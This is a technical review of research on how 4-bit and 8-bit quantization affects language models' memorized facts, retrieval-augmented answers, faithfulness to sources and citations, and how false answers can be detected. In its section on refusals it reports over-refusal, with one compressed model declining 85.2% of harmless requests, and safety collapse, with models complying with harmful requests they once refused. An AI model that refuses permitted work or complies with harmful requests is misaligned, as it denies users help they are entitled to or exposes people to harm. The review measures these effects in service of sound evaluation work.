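| Model and training | 16 bits | Q8_0 | Q4_K_M | AWQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, full fine-tuning | 30.3 | 30.3 | 23.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, full fine-tuning | 26.6 | 26.6 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, full fine-tuning | 30.3 | 30.3 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, full fine-tuning | 30.0 | – | 16.0 | 3.0 |
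| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 30.0 | – | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 28.0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA at ten times the learning rate | 30.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 7.0 |

Rounding to 8 bits had no measurable effect. At 4 bits, the models trained with ordinary LoRA reproduced none of the numbers, and neither did two smaller LoRA models that had reproduced 23% and 26% of them at 16 bits. Training with a higher learning rate changed the weights more, and most of the numbers then survived rounding to Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format.

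Rounding can cause these losses without erasing the update. GPTQ left the update to the 1B model almost intact on average, yet the quantized model reproduced none of the numbers. A number counts as reproduced only if every token is right. Kapelinski and Kreutz found that where the fully fine-tuned 1B model was reciting a memorized number, AWQ changed its preferred token 78% of the time and Q4_K_M 48%. In the fixed wording of the invented emails, they changed it 0% and 0.3% of the time. The 16-bit model gave its preferred token an average probability of 71% in the numbers and more than 99.9% in the fixed wording.

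Narrow leads, described in the previous section, could explain part of this result but not all of it. In ordinary emails that the model had not seen, its preferred token had a probability of only 55%, yet AWQ changed that token just 30% of the time. Kapelinski and Kreutz found that the rounding errors affected the memorized token's score more than random errors of the same size would.

If citations behave the same way, a 4-bit assistant that cites from memory would keep the format of its references but get the titles or identifiers wrong. The result for AWQ on the fully fine-tuned 3B model doesn't fit this pattern. AWQ changed 90% of the tokens even in the fixed wording, and the researchers could not explain why.

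They attribute AWQ's larger losses to its use of calibration data, since GPTQ also uses it and Q4_K_M does not. AWQ's files are slightly smaller, but an AWQ version with about 4.5 bits per weight, close to Q4_K_M's 4.7, still reproduced none of the numbers. An organization worried about leaking customer records might therefore prefer AWQ, while one whose assistant must recall document titles might do better with Q4_K_M or 8 bits, though nobody has tested titles this way.

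The models' general abilities declined much less. AWQ changed the 1B model's scores by about 2 points or less on three standard tests of science and common sense. In this experiment, strings learned in fine-tuning were more fragile than the base model's abilities, but the comparison is uneven because random reference numbers are much harder to retain than common sense. A fairer comparison would use equally rare strings from the original training.

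### Calibration data, protected weights and training for rounding

Calibrating on text from the assistant's own field seems to help little at 4 bits. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, replaced purely general calibration text with a mixture that included training examples from some of the tests. At 2 bits, one method, SignRound V2, gained 1.83 points in average accuracy over ten tests. At 4 bits, none of the four main methods, including GPTQ and AWQ, changed by more than 0.1 points. The 4-bit models were already within about a point of the originals, so there was little accuracy left to recover.

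About 90% of the gain at 2 bits remained when the calibration examples marked wrong answers as correct. Calibration apparently helped the models with a kind of task without teaching them facts. Similarly, when Kapelinski and Kreutz calibrated AWQ on the invented emails themselves, the 1B model still reproduced none of the reference numbers. Calibration text full of document titles may therefore do little to help an assistant remember them.

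A second approach keeps the most important weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, score each weight $\theta$ as

$$S(\theta) = I_{\text{target}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

where $I_{\text{target}}$ measures how strongly the weight affects the behavior they want to protect, and $I_{\text{gen}}$ how strongly it affects general text. Both are averages of the squared gradient, which is large when a small change to the weight greatly changes the training loss. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits would raise the average from 4 to 4.12 bits, not counting the record of which weights they are.

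Al Hakim and colleagues report that this reduces the damage to fairness and safety. An organization could instead calculate $I_{\text{target}}$ from correctly cited answers and justified abstentions, but nobody appears to have tried this. The organization would have to score all the weights, including those that fine-tuning did not change. When Masud and Shefa rounded only the output layer to 3 bits, the preference for pandas that the model had learned from numbers fell from about 54% to 42%, although fine-tuning had not changed that layer.

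*DAQ* (2026) explicitly aims to preserve the changes from later training when rounding. This could help with updates that rounding would otherwise erase. But Masud and Shefa's two 4-bit methods both preserved the overall change and still moved the preference in opposite directions, so a developer would also have to check the behavior itself.

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, whenever the model computes an answer, but keeps unrounded copies in which small changes can build up. The loss then reflects the rounded model's performance, so training can continue until that model also shows the learned habit. Liquid AI, which makes the base model of lewisdog's assistant, uses a variant called quantization-aware distillation, in which a rounded model learns to imitate the original's outputs. At 230 and 350 million weights, the resulting Q4_0 models match the quality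 of ordinary Q5_K_M versions, which use about one more bit per weight.

These results measure general quality, not citation. An organization that fine-tuned such a model afterward would probably have to repeat the process, since the new weights would no longer be fitted to the 4-bit levels. The extra training can also weaken other behaviors. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which quantization-aware training damaged safety behavior more than rounding after training did. Including cited answers and abstentions in the training data for this step might help preserve those behaviors, but this is also untested.

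## Quantized models reading sources placed in front of them

Quantizing a model to 8 bits usually does little harm to its ability to answer from retrieved documents. At 4 bits the harm can be large, even though the model can copy facts from the documents instead of recalling them. Some models lose much of their ability to find a passage in a very long input, and one model's answers became much less faithful when researchers compressed its stored copy of the documents. None of these experiments scored citations. The closest measures are whether the model found the right text and whether that text supports the answer.

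A developer can separately quantize three parts of an assistant that answers from documents. The label "4-bit" on a downloaded model normally refers to the weights of the model that writes the answer. The KV cache, which holds that model's intermediate values for the documents, usually stays at 16 bits unless someone changes a setting. The retriever, which searches the collection, is often a separate small model with its own weights.

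### 4-bit weights and very long inputs

Mekala and colleagues tested five weight quantization methods on five models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights, and Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion), using 9,700 examples from five tasks. Three tasks had inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. The other two asked for biographies and stories, with no documents to read. The table gives the average loss over all models and tasks.

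| Method | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|
| FP8 | 0.2 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 0.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 1.8 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 2.7 |
| NF4 | 6.9 |

Some losses on search tasks were much larger than the averages. In RULER, the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key in thousands of tokens of other text. In one version the value is a random 32-character identifier, which makes the task a little like copying a document number. With 8,000 tokens of input, the quantized models scored close to the originals under every method. The 4-bit losses appeared at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and averaged up to 23 points at 128,000. Over these two lengths, Llama 8B lost 30.7 points with NF4 and Qwen 7B lost 29.7.

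A second test, ONERULER, covers 26 languages, and half of its questions have no answer in the text, so the model should reply that there is none. Under NF4, Llama 70B's score fell 59 points, while that of the similarly sized Qwen 72B rose 0.6. Failing to report missing answers could account for at most 50 points of Llama 70B's loss, so it must also have failed to find text that was there. Averaged over all five tasks, Llama 70B lost 32 points and Qwen 72B hardly any. The 4-bit losses were smaller in English (2.1 to 4.6 points) than in other widely used languages, where scores fell 14 points under NF4.

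Most assistants pass a model a few retrieved passages rather than a whole novel, so the results at 8,000 tokens are closer to ordinary use. The long-input results matter for a company that skips retrieval and puts an entire manual into the input. NF4 is the default 4-bit method in some popular software, so a developer may be using it without having chosen it.

More recent models may hold up better. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid in which some layers keep a running summary of the text. A 4-bit version still retrieved perfectly at 64,000 tokens, though nobody tested it at 128,000. *LinQuant* (2026), however, found that low-precision arithmetic hurt another hybrid, Nemotron-H, more as the text got longer. The gap to the 16-bit version was wider at 8,000 tokens than at 4,000, especially when the model had to tell several keys apart.

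The biographies test recall, and their scores changed little. FP8 raised the factuality score by 0.8 points and NF4 lowered it by 2.1. Scores fell most, by up to 3.7 points, for very well-known people. The earlier account of rare facts would predict the largest drops for obscure people, but the models already scored so badly on them that those scores could not fall much further.

### Shorter inputs with competing passages

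Researchers first tested quantized models with retrieval on short inputs. In 2024, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang used AWQ to round six models with 7 or 8 billion weights to 4 bits (*The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). In one task, the model predicted a customer's star rating of a product from that customer's earlier reviews. The table shows the change in average rating error after rounding, so a positive number means a worse result.

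| Earlier reviews in the input | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | OpenChat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.9% | +5.9% | +7.8% |
| One | +1.1% | +10.8% | −5.5% |
| Five | +23.3% | +13.0% | −1.8% |
| As many as fit in 4,096 tokens | +80.2% | +23.1% | −1.8% |

Quantization did not hurt Llama 2's performance when it had no documents, but hurt it a great deal when it had many. Yazan and colleagues conclude that a small model that does a task well keeps its ability after quantization. OpenChat fits this conclusion, but Llama 3 doesn't fit it well. With the fullest input, Llama 3 had the third-lowest error of the six models and still got 23% worse when quantized. In the other task, writing a title for a scientific abstract, it got only 2.6% worse with the same amount of input. Both tasks test how well a model imitates a person's habits, not whether documents support its answers.

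Selim, Hamed and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Native Multimodal RAG*, report faithfulness scores for 4-bit weights, which few papers do. They ran a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with retrieval and kept its KV cache at 16 bits. Faithfulness was 0.618 with 16-bit weights, 0.604 with AWQ and 0.583 with NF4. With AWQ, the score for matching the reference answer rose slightly, from 0.164 to 0.168, while faithfulness fell. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't explain how faithfulness was measured or on how many answers, so they are only weak evidence that 4-bit weights modestly reduce faithfulness.

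A short input can still be difficult if it contains several similar candidates for the answer. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026), in *Compress and Forget*, gave models a few hundred tokens in which a person's mood, occupation or favorite color changed many times, then asked for the latest value. They rounded only the weights, using the bitsandbytes library. For each model, the table gives the percentage of correct answers at the number of updates that best revealed differences. The last column counts the answers that were right only at 16 bits and those right only at 4 bits.

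| Model | Updates | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Lost / gained at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 40 / 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 37.4 | 129 / 50 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 54 / 15 |

At 4 bits, the models more often gave an outdated value of the right attribute. Over all questions, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%, and Phi's rose, so the problem would not have been visible in a single overall score. The small losses at 8 bits were statistically significant for Mistral and Phi but not for Qwen.

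An assistant faces a similar task when its search returns several editions of one manual. Few collections hold 64 editions, though. With up to 32 updates, Qwen was at least 96% accurate at every precision. The effect also reversed when the values were numbers, such as temperatures. If the same is true of manuals, 4-bit rounding is more likely to make an assistant confuse the old and new names of a part than the old and new service intervals.

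### A compressed cache and less faithful answers

A model reads its documents through the KV cache. Each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To write the next token, the layer compares a query vector $q$ with all the keys and uses the results to mix the values:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values, $d$ is the length of each vector, and softmax turns the comparison scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose the right passage scores 2.0 and a misleading one 1.0, giving them shares of 73% and 27%. If rounding the keys changes the scores to 1.6 and 1.4, the shares become 55% and 45%, and the misleading passage contributes much more to the output. *KVTuner* (2025) describes how such errors build up from layer to layer and from one generated token to the next.

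Some retrieval systems compute the cache for their documents in advance and keep it on disk, which saves time when a question arrives but takes a lot of space. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each storing four keys and four values of 128 numbers per token. Each token therefore takes 28,672 numbers, or 57 KB at 16 bits. A manual of 250,000 tokens would need about 14 GB, as much as the model's weights.

Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, tested how rounding such a system's cache affects its faithfulness. They used Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the precision of the cache, keeping the weights at 16 bits. For each question, the model read one, three or five retrieved passages in a single pass. The researchers then stored the cache at 16, 8 or 4 bits, converted it back to 16 bits and let the model answer. In a preliminary check on 50 examples, storing and reloading the 16-bit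 cache did not change the results.

The study used 300 questions from each of two datasets, RGB and HotpotQA. RGB mixes useful passages with distracting ones, and HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two passages. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the passages supported each answer, and two smaller models also judged this as a check.

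The 8-bit cache was nearly as good as the 16-bit cache on every measure. The 4-bit cache made both correctness and support worse. The table compares the 4-bit and 16-bit caches and shows how many answers improved and how many got worse.

| Change from 16 to 4 bits | RGB | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 133 | 117 |
| Wrong to right | 10 | 24 |
| Correctness unchanged, support lost | 231 | 173 |
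| Correctness unchanged, support gained | 24 | 31 |

Where correctness did not change but support did, support worsened in 231 of 255 cases on RGB (90.6%) and 173 of 204 on HotpotQA (84.8%). The figure in the paper's abstract, "over 90%", is true of RGB but not of HotpotQA or the two combined (88%).

These shares show the direction of the changes, not how common they were. The RGB counts add up to more than 300, so they must combine the tests with different numbers of passages. If they cover all three tests, there were 900 pairs of answers for each dataset. Correctness stayed the same in 757 of the RGB pairs, and about 31% of those lost their support, compared with about 23% for HotpotQA.

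The abstract describes these as answers that "remain factually correct", but the group also includes answers that were wrong both times. Asad and colleagues don't count the two kinds separately. An accuracy test would miss the correct answers that have lost their support, though it already catches the wrong ones.

Their claim that accuracy measures are "blind" to the damage is too strong, because accuracy fell by about 14 points on RGB and 10 on HotpotQA in the same count of 900 pairs. A company that ran an ordinary accuracy test on this 4-bit cache would have noticed a problem but underestimated the harm.

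In a hand-checked sample, the judge agreed with human labels on 92% of the RGB answers but only 76% of the HotpotQA answers. Random mistakes by the judge would produce false changes in both directions, so they can't easily explain such a lopsided result. However, some of the lost support may be due to a general breakdown in the model's output. With five passages, up to 6% of the answers generated with the 4-bit cache were empty or repeated the same text in a loop, which never happened at 8 or 16 bits.

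The harm seemed to grow with the amount of text. On RGB, as scored by one of the smaller judging models, the 4-bit cache raised the rate of unsupported answers by 9 points with one passage and by 26 with five. On HotpotQA the increases were 5 and 25 points. Three passage counts are too few to establish a trend statistically. There is stronger evidence that distracting passages added to the harm, since the increase on RGB grew with their share even when the number of passages stayed the same.

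As with weights, the stored scales take up some of the space saved. The 4-bit cache, which had a scale and an offset for every 64 values, shrank by a factor of 3.6 instead of 4, and the 8-bit cache by 1.9 instead of 2. The manual's 14 GB would shrink to about 7.4 GB at 8 bits or 4 GB at 4 bits.

### A fragile model and a simple rounding method

Asad and colleagues tested only one model, which is unusually sensitive to cache rounding. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the caches of eleven models, again with the weights at 16 bits, and counted how many refusals of harmful requests turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 kept nearly all of theirs even at 3 bits. Qwen began to fail at 6 bits, where its perplexity on ordinary text was also about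 1,800 times higher, so the whole model had broken down, not just its refusals. Asad and colleagues' finer scales probably prevented a collapse that severe, but their figures may still overstate the effect on Llama or Gemma.

Better rounding methods also do much less damage at a similar size. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested the newer Qwen3-8B on questions whose answers appear word for word in the input. The table gives the share of exact answers.

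| Cache | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Simple 4-bit rounding | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| The paper's method, 4.89 bits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

*D-Quant* (2026) averages 86.5 on RULER with the same model at 2.26 bits per value, compared with 87.3 at 16 bits. Both papers measured accuracy, so it remains unknown whether these methods also keep answers faithful.

8-bit caches also differ in how safe they are. Xu and colleagues simulated an 8-bit integer cache for Qwen2.5-7B, and the model lost 0.2% of its refusals. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the loss was 7.1% with one FP8 format and 30.3% with another. The worse format uses more of its 8 bits for the range of values and fewer for their precision. Developers use FP8 caches in practice. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes setting the scales of one with 128 records of long agent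 tasks, and reports only marginal losses in quality for the final quantized versions. An organization that relies on an 8-bit cache should therefore find out which format the cache uses.

### Refusals that rise or fall

A domain assistant should decline to answer when its documents don't contain the answer, but compression can make it decline less often. In Asad and colleagues' test with a single HotpotQA passage, the 4-bit cache cut the refusal rate from 0.513 to 0.317, or from about 154 of the 300 questions to 95. These questions need at least two passages, so declining was often the right response. The extra guesses raised the accuracy score because a guess is sometimes right and a refusal never counts as correct. Some of the 173 HotpotQA answers that lost support may have been refusals that turned into wrong guesses.

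Rounding weights had the opposite effect in Mekala and colleagues' biography task. Llama 70B gave no checkable claim in 29% of its responses at 16 bits, 30% at 8 bits (FP8) and 52% at 4 bits (NF4). Most of the small drop in factuality scores at 4 bits came from these responses, not from additional false claims. The two results are hard to compare because the models, compressed parts and tasks differ. A response without a checkable claim may also be either a deliberate refusal or a vague answer.

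Very coarse rounding can make a model both refuse requests it should answer and answer requests it should refuse. When Xu and colleagues cut the cache of Yi-9B to 2 bits, it refused 85.2% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. The model had lost much of its ability to distinguish harmless requests from unsafe ones. Refusing unsafe requests differs from noticing that documents lack the needed information, but a test of either needs both questions the model should answer and questions it shouldn't.

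*Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) proposes training models to refuse when compression has removed the evidence for an answer. It deals with eviction, which deletes cache entries that seem unimportant. Eviction may remove the necessary passage completely, and from that point refusing is correct. Quantization rounds every entry, making each slightly less precise, so it is harder to label which training examples the model should refuse.

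### A retriever that finds different passages

Weight quantization can also be applied to the retriever, which is a separate model from the one that writes the answer. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) found in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* that retrievers are much more sensitive to weight quantization than their accuracy scores suggest.

Retrievers rank documents by the similarity of vectors, and as with package names, rounding can reverse a narrow lead. Suppose the pump manufacturer's service manual scores 0.712 for a question about oil and the installation guide scores 0.709. If rounding moves each score by up to 0.004, the manual may fall to 0.708 while the guide rises to 0.713 and takes first place. With $\varepsilon$ as the largest change in any score, the top document is certain to stay on top only if

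$$s_1 - s_2 \geq 2\varepsilon$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two highest scores. In this example the lead would have to be at least 0.008.

Retrievers seldom score the top document far above the next one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches a retriever to separate the right document from only a sample of the wrong ones. A classifier, however, learns to separate the right category from all the others. The researchers tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small text model, in both roles. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 8.6% of its answers as a classifier and the top result for 41.2% of queries as a retriever.

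They then tested a complete retrieval system with 2.68 million passages and 2,255 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They rounded only the model that turns questions into vectors. The passage vectors and Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the answers, stayed at full precision. Because Qwen3-8B always chose the most likely token, every changed answer came from a change in the passages it received. The table compares six ways of rounding to 4 bits. AdaRound learns whether to round each weight up or down.

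| Rounding method | Exact match (%) | Answer in the passages (%) | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 65.0 | – | – | – |
| Round-to-nearest | 41.2 | 61.8 | 731 | 106 | 70 |
| HQQ | 42.0 | 62.4 | 677 | 101 | 83 |
| GPTQ | 41.7 | 63.9 | 548 | 77 | 54 |
| GPTQ, reordered | 42.7 | 64.5 | 589 | 65 | 64 |
| AWQ | 41.9 | 62.9 | 675 | 90 | 70 |
| AdaRound | 41.8 | 63.3 | 631 | 82 | 60 |

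Round-to-nearest lowered exact match by only 1.5 points but changed 32% of the answers. The reordered version of GPTQ, which rounds the most influential weights first, didn't affect exact match but changed 26% of the answers.

### How an accuracy score hides a change of source

An accuracy score records only the difference between gains and losses. For round-to-nearest, that is

$$\frac{70 - 106}{2255} = -1.6\%$$

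which agrees with the measured fall apart from rounding. The 176 answers that switched between right and wrong mostly cancel out. The other 555 changed answers don't affect the score at all, because they were wrong both times or matched a reference answer both times. Not all of these changes matter to a user. Exact match can reject a correct answer in unexpected wording, so some of the 555 may be two phrasings of the same fact.

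A source can also change while the answer stays the same. Suppose the full-precision retriever finds the P4 service manual, and the assistant answers "every 500 hours" and cites it. The rounded retriever finds the installation guide instead. The model learned the interval in fine-tuning, so it gives the same answer but cites the guide. Accuracy is unchanged, but the answer is now misattributed. Such cases are not among the 731, which include only changed answers. Zhou and colleagues did not ask their system for citations, so the number that would have changed is unknown.

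The replacement passages were often worse. Zhou and colleagues tested six retrieval models and six rounding methods on four collections with relevance labels. When a relevant document lost first place at 4 bits, an irrelevant one replaced it in 66% of cases. For Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with round-to-nearest, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by only 7.5%, but 22.2% of the queries that had a relevant document in first place no longer did. The measure covers the top ten results, so a document that slips from first place to third still counts for half as much. An assistant that reads five passages would still receive that document, which is one reason the answers suffered less than the rankings.

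Rounding a small retriever saves little memory. One with 0.6 billion weights needs 1.2 GB at 16 bits and 0.3 GB at 4 bits, so an organization can avoid this damage by using 0.9 GB more. Using 8 bits may be a reasonable compromise, but Zhou and colleagues did not run the question-answering test at that precision. When they rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits, the top document for the typical query still lacked a safe lead over the second. They propose that developers who need the space give extra bits to the layers that most affect this lead. At an average of 3.5 bits per weight, this recovered 60% to 73% of the benefit of going from 3 bits to 4.

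There seems to be no published test of a system in which the answering model's weights, its cache and the retriever are all quantized. Quantizing all three could do more damage than their separate effects added together, because a quantized retriever returns more irrelevant passages, and Asad and colleagues found that a 4-bit cache did the most harm when many of the passages were distracting.

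## Detecting false answers and citations from 4-bit models

Suppose a 4-bit version of the pump assistant tells a technician to change the P4's oil every 800 hours and cites the *P4 Installation Guide*. The right interval is 500 hours, and the guide covers only mounting and wiring. The manufacturer could look up the reference, compare the answer with the cited text, read the model's internal values, or ask the same question several times. The table shows which of the four failures from the first section each check can catch. The entries are inferred from how the checks work, because nobody seems to have run all four on one assistant.

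| Check | False statement | Fabricated citation | Misattribution | True answer, unsupported by its source | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the reference | No | Yes | No | No | A database search |
| Compare the answer with the cited text | Only if other documents cover it | No text to compare | Yes | Yes | One short generation, then many runs of a small model |
| Read internal values | Often | Untested | If the answer is false | No | Labeled examples, then very little |
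| Ask several times | If the answers vary | Untested | If the answers vary | No | About ten answers per question |

### Looking up the reference

A lookup can catch many invented references from small models that cite from memory. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project, Goyal found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented 85.5% of its references when answering real medical questions. People miss such references. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that some have appeared in papers accepted at major machine-learning conferences, and that reference lists have grown too long to check by hand.

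Automatic lookups can be wrong. CiteVal, for example, accepted invented titles that closely resembled real ones. Public databases also don't list a company's manuals, so the pump manufacturer would have to search its own catalog. That search would find the installation guide and pass the answer without checking whether the guide supports it. Restricting the assistant to known titles wouldn't check this either.

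Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found that stricter citation requirements in the prompt went with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the models more often made unsupported claims. Strict prompts might still be worthwhile for an organization that looks up references, because a lookup can find an invalid reference but not an unsupported claim.

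The study covered only 36 documents from four commercial systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. This averages nine documents per system, divided further among different prompts, so the result is only suggestive. It also provides little evidence about a small local model at 4 bits.

### Testing whether the source supports the answer

The next check compares the answer with the text of the source. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents HallDetect, a program that does this on one consumer graphics card. A 4-bit language model first splits the answer into single claims, copying them word for word even if they look wrong. The program then divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages of different lengths. A separate entailment model with 435 million weights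 compares each claim with each passage and estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

The score for claim $c$ uses the most supportive passage and the most contradictory one, which may be different:

$$s(c) = \max_k P(\text{support} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

HallDetect combines the scores of $n$ claims into

$$1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

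and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, the result is automatically 1.

The service manual contradicts the claim about 800 hours, so comparing the two would flag the answer. But the cited installation guide doesn't mention oil, so comparing the claim with it might give probabilities of 0.05 for support and 0.03 for contradiction, and therefore a score of 0.02. If this is the only claim, the result for the whole answer is 0.98 and HallDetect flags it. If the answer also contains nine well-supported claims that score 0.9 each, the result is only 0.39 and the answer passes. The manufacturer could avoid this by reading the scores of the individual claims, which HallDetect also provides.

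To test citations, the program has to compare each claim only with the document cited for it. Suppose the assistant gives the right interval, 500 hours, but still cites the installation guide. If the program compares the claim with everything the search retrieved, it will find support in the service manual and miss the wrong citation. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test this kind of check, because each of their examples had a single source and no citations.

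They ran HallDetect using 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to extract the claims. In the table, precision is the share of flagged texts that contained a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated texts that the program flagged. $F_1$ is their harmonic mean. Each range covers the three models.

| Material | $F_1$ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.734–0.771 | 0.580–0.643 | 0.961–1.000 |
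| Summaries of conversations | 0.333–0.362 | 0.209–0.224 | 0.818–0.947 |
| Summaries with planted errors | 0.678–0.731 | 0.533–0.623 | 0.864–0.952 |
| Biomedical answers | 0.455–0.672 | 0.305–0.512 | 0.893–0.980 |

HallDetect misses few hallucinations but raises many false alarms. About four in ten of its warnings were wrong for news, and nearly four in five were wrong for conversations. Its high recall also raises its $F_1$ score, which makes it look more accurate than it is. If half of the texts contain a hallucination, a program that flags every text has an $F_1$ of 0.67.

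On the news summaries, the same 4-bit models did much worse when they judged the text themselves by reasoning step by step, with $F_1$ ranging from 0.321 for Llama to 0.589 for Gemma. A method that writes five new summaries and measures how far they differ from the original scored 0.686 to 0.731, slightly below HallDetect.

Oukelmoun and colleagues suggest that quantization may have made the judges unstable. The experiment can't show this, because it ran all the generating models at 4 bits, with no 16-bit comparison. Llama may be a poor judge at any precision, or a poor match for the prompt. HallDetect was also unstable on the biomedical answers, which are the closest to a domain assistant's work. Its $F_1$ was 0.672 when Llama extracted the claims and 0.455 when Mistral did.

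The method generates text only once, from the short answer rather than the long source. Verifying ten claims can take up to 310 runs of the entailment model, which fits in less than 1 GB of memory. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure how long this takes. The program extracts at most ten claims, so it leaves part of a long answer unchecked. It can also report a false contradiction when splitting the answer into claims separates a pronoun from the noun it refers to, and it can't detect errors in the source.

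### Reading hidden states

A check can also use the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer, called hidden states. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these vectors:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, and training sets the numbers $w$ and $b$ using answers already labeled true or false.

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes to distinguish true answers from false ones using the hidden state at the last token of each answer. The three models tested had 7 or 8 billion weights and were all in the 4-bit NF4 format. Results are given as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.904 to 0.915 on common misconceptions,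 0.921 to 0.960 on claims about Wikipedia facts, and at least 0.997 on the other two test sets. These figures are for the best layer in each test, but using one fixed layer per model would have lowered them by at most 0.02.

The test was easier than real use in several ways. The model only read answers supplied by the benchmarks, whereas an assistant has to be checked on text it wrote. In one of the two easiest sets, GPT-style models wrote the false answers, so a probe might partly have recognized their style. Half of the answers were false by design. The probes were right about 80% to 83% of the time on the misconceptions. If a probe were right 82% of the time on both true and false answers, and only one answer in twenty were false, about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms.

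Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so it is unknown whether a probe trained on general questions would work for pump maintenance. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives some reason to doubt it, because it describes a similar classifier as performing well on familiar data and poorly on unfamiliar data. Aiersilan also did not run the models at 16 bits, so the study shows that probes can work on 4-bit models but not whether rounding weakens them.

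A second internal signal may suit assistants that retrieve documents. Aiersilan measured how widely the last token of an answer spreads its first-layer attention over the preceding text. When the input included a passage with the relevant facts, attention was more concentrated for true answers, and this measure alone scored 0.866 to 0.941. The measure did not work well on the sets without such a passage.

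Both signals require almost no extra computation once the model has processed the answer, but they require access to the model's internal values, and a probe also needs labeled examples. Neither signal identifies which document an answer came from. A probe might therefore flag "800 hours" for the technician, but it would have no basis for flagging "500 hours" cited to the wrong manual.

### Asking the question several times

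A model that isn't sure of an answer often gives different ones when asked again. Vipulanandan and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used an entailment model to group those with the same meaning, so that "every 500 hours" and "after 500 hours of running" would count as one answer. They then calculated

$$H = -\log \sum_j p_j^2$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the total probability in group $j$. If the pump assistant's answers put 80% on 500 hours and 20% on 800 hours, $H$ is 0.39 with natural logarithms. It is 0 if all the answers agree and 2.30 if there are ten different, equally likely ones. The full method also estimates how unstable each answer's probability is, using mathematics from quantum physics, and adjusts the probabilities before calculating $H$.

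Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 116 experiments with eight models of 1 to 13 billion weights, four sets of questions, and versions at 16, 8 and 4 bits. AUROC fell slightly at lower precision, but the ranking of the detection methods stayed largely the same, with their own method usually first. Their method is the only check considered here that was tested at several precisions. But they give the scores by precision only in charts, and they did not always test the same models at each precision. For full-sentence answers, for example, they used three models at 16 bits and five at 8 and 4 bits, so part of any difference could come from the choice of models.

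Aiersilan also tested methods based on repeated answers, and none scored above 0.541. This doesn't contradict the other study, because Aiersilan's datasets paired each question with both a true and a false answer, while the repeated answers depended only on the question. The methods therefore had almost no information for telling the true answer from the false one.

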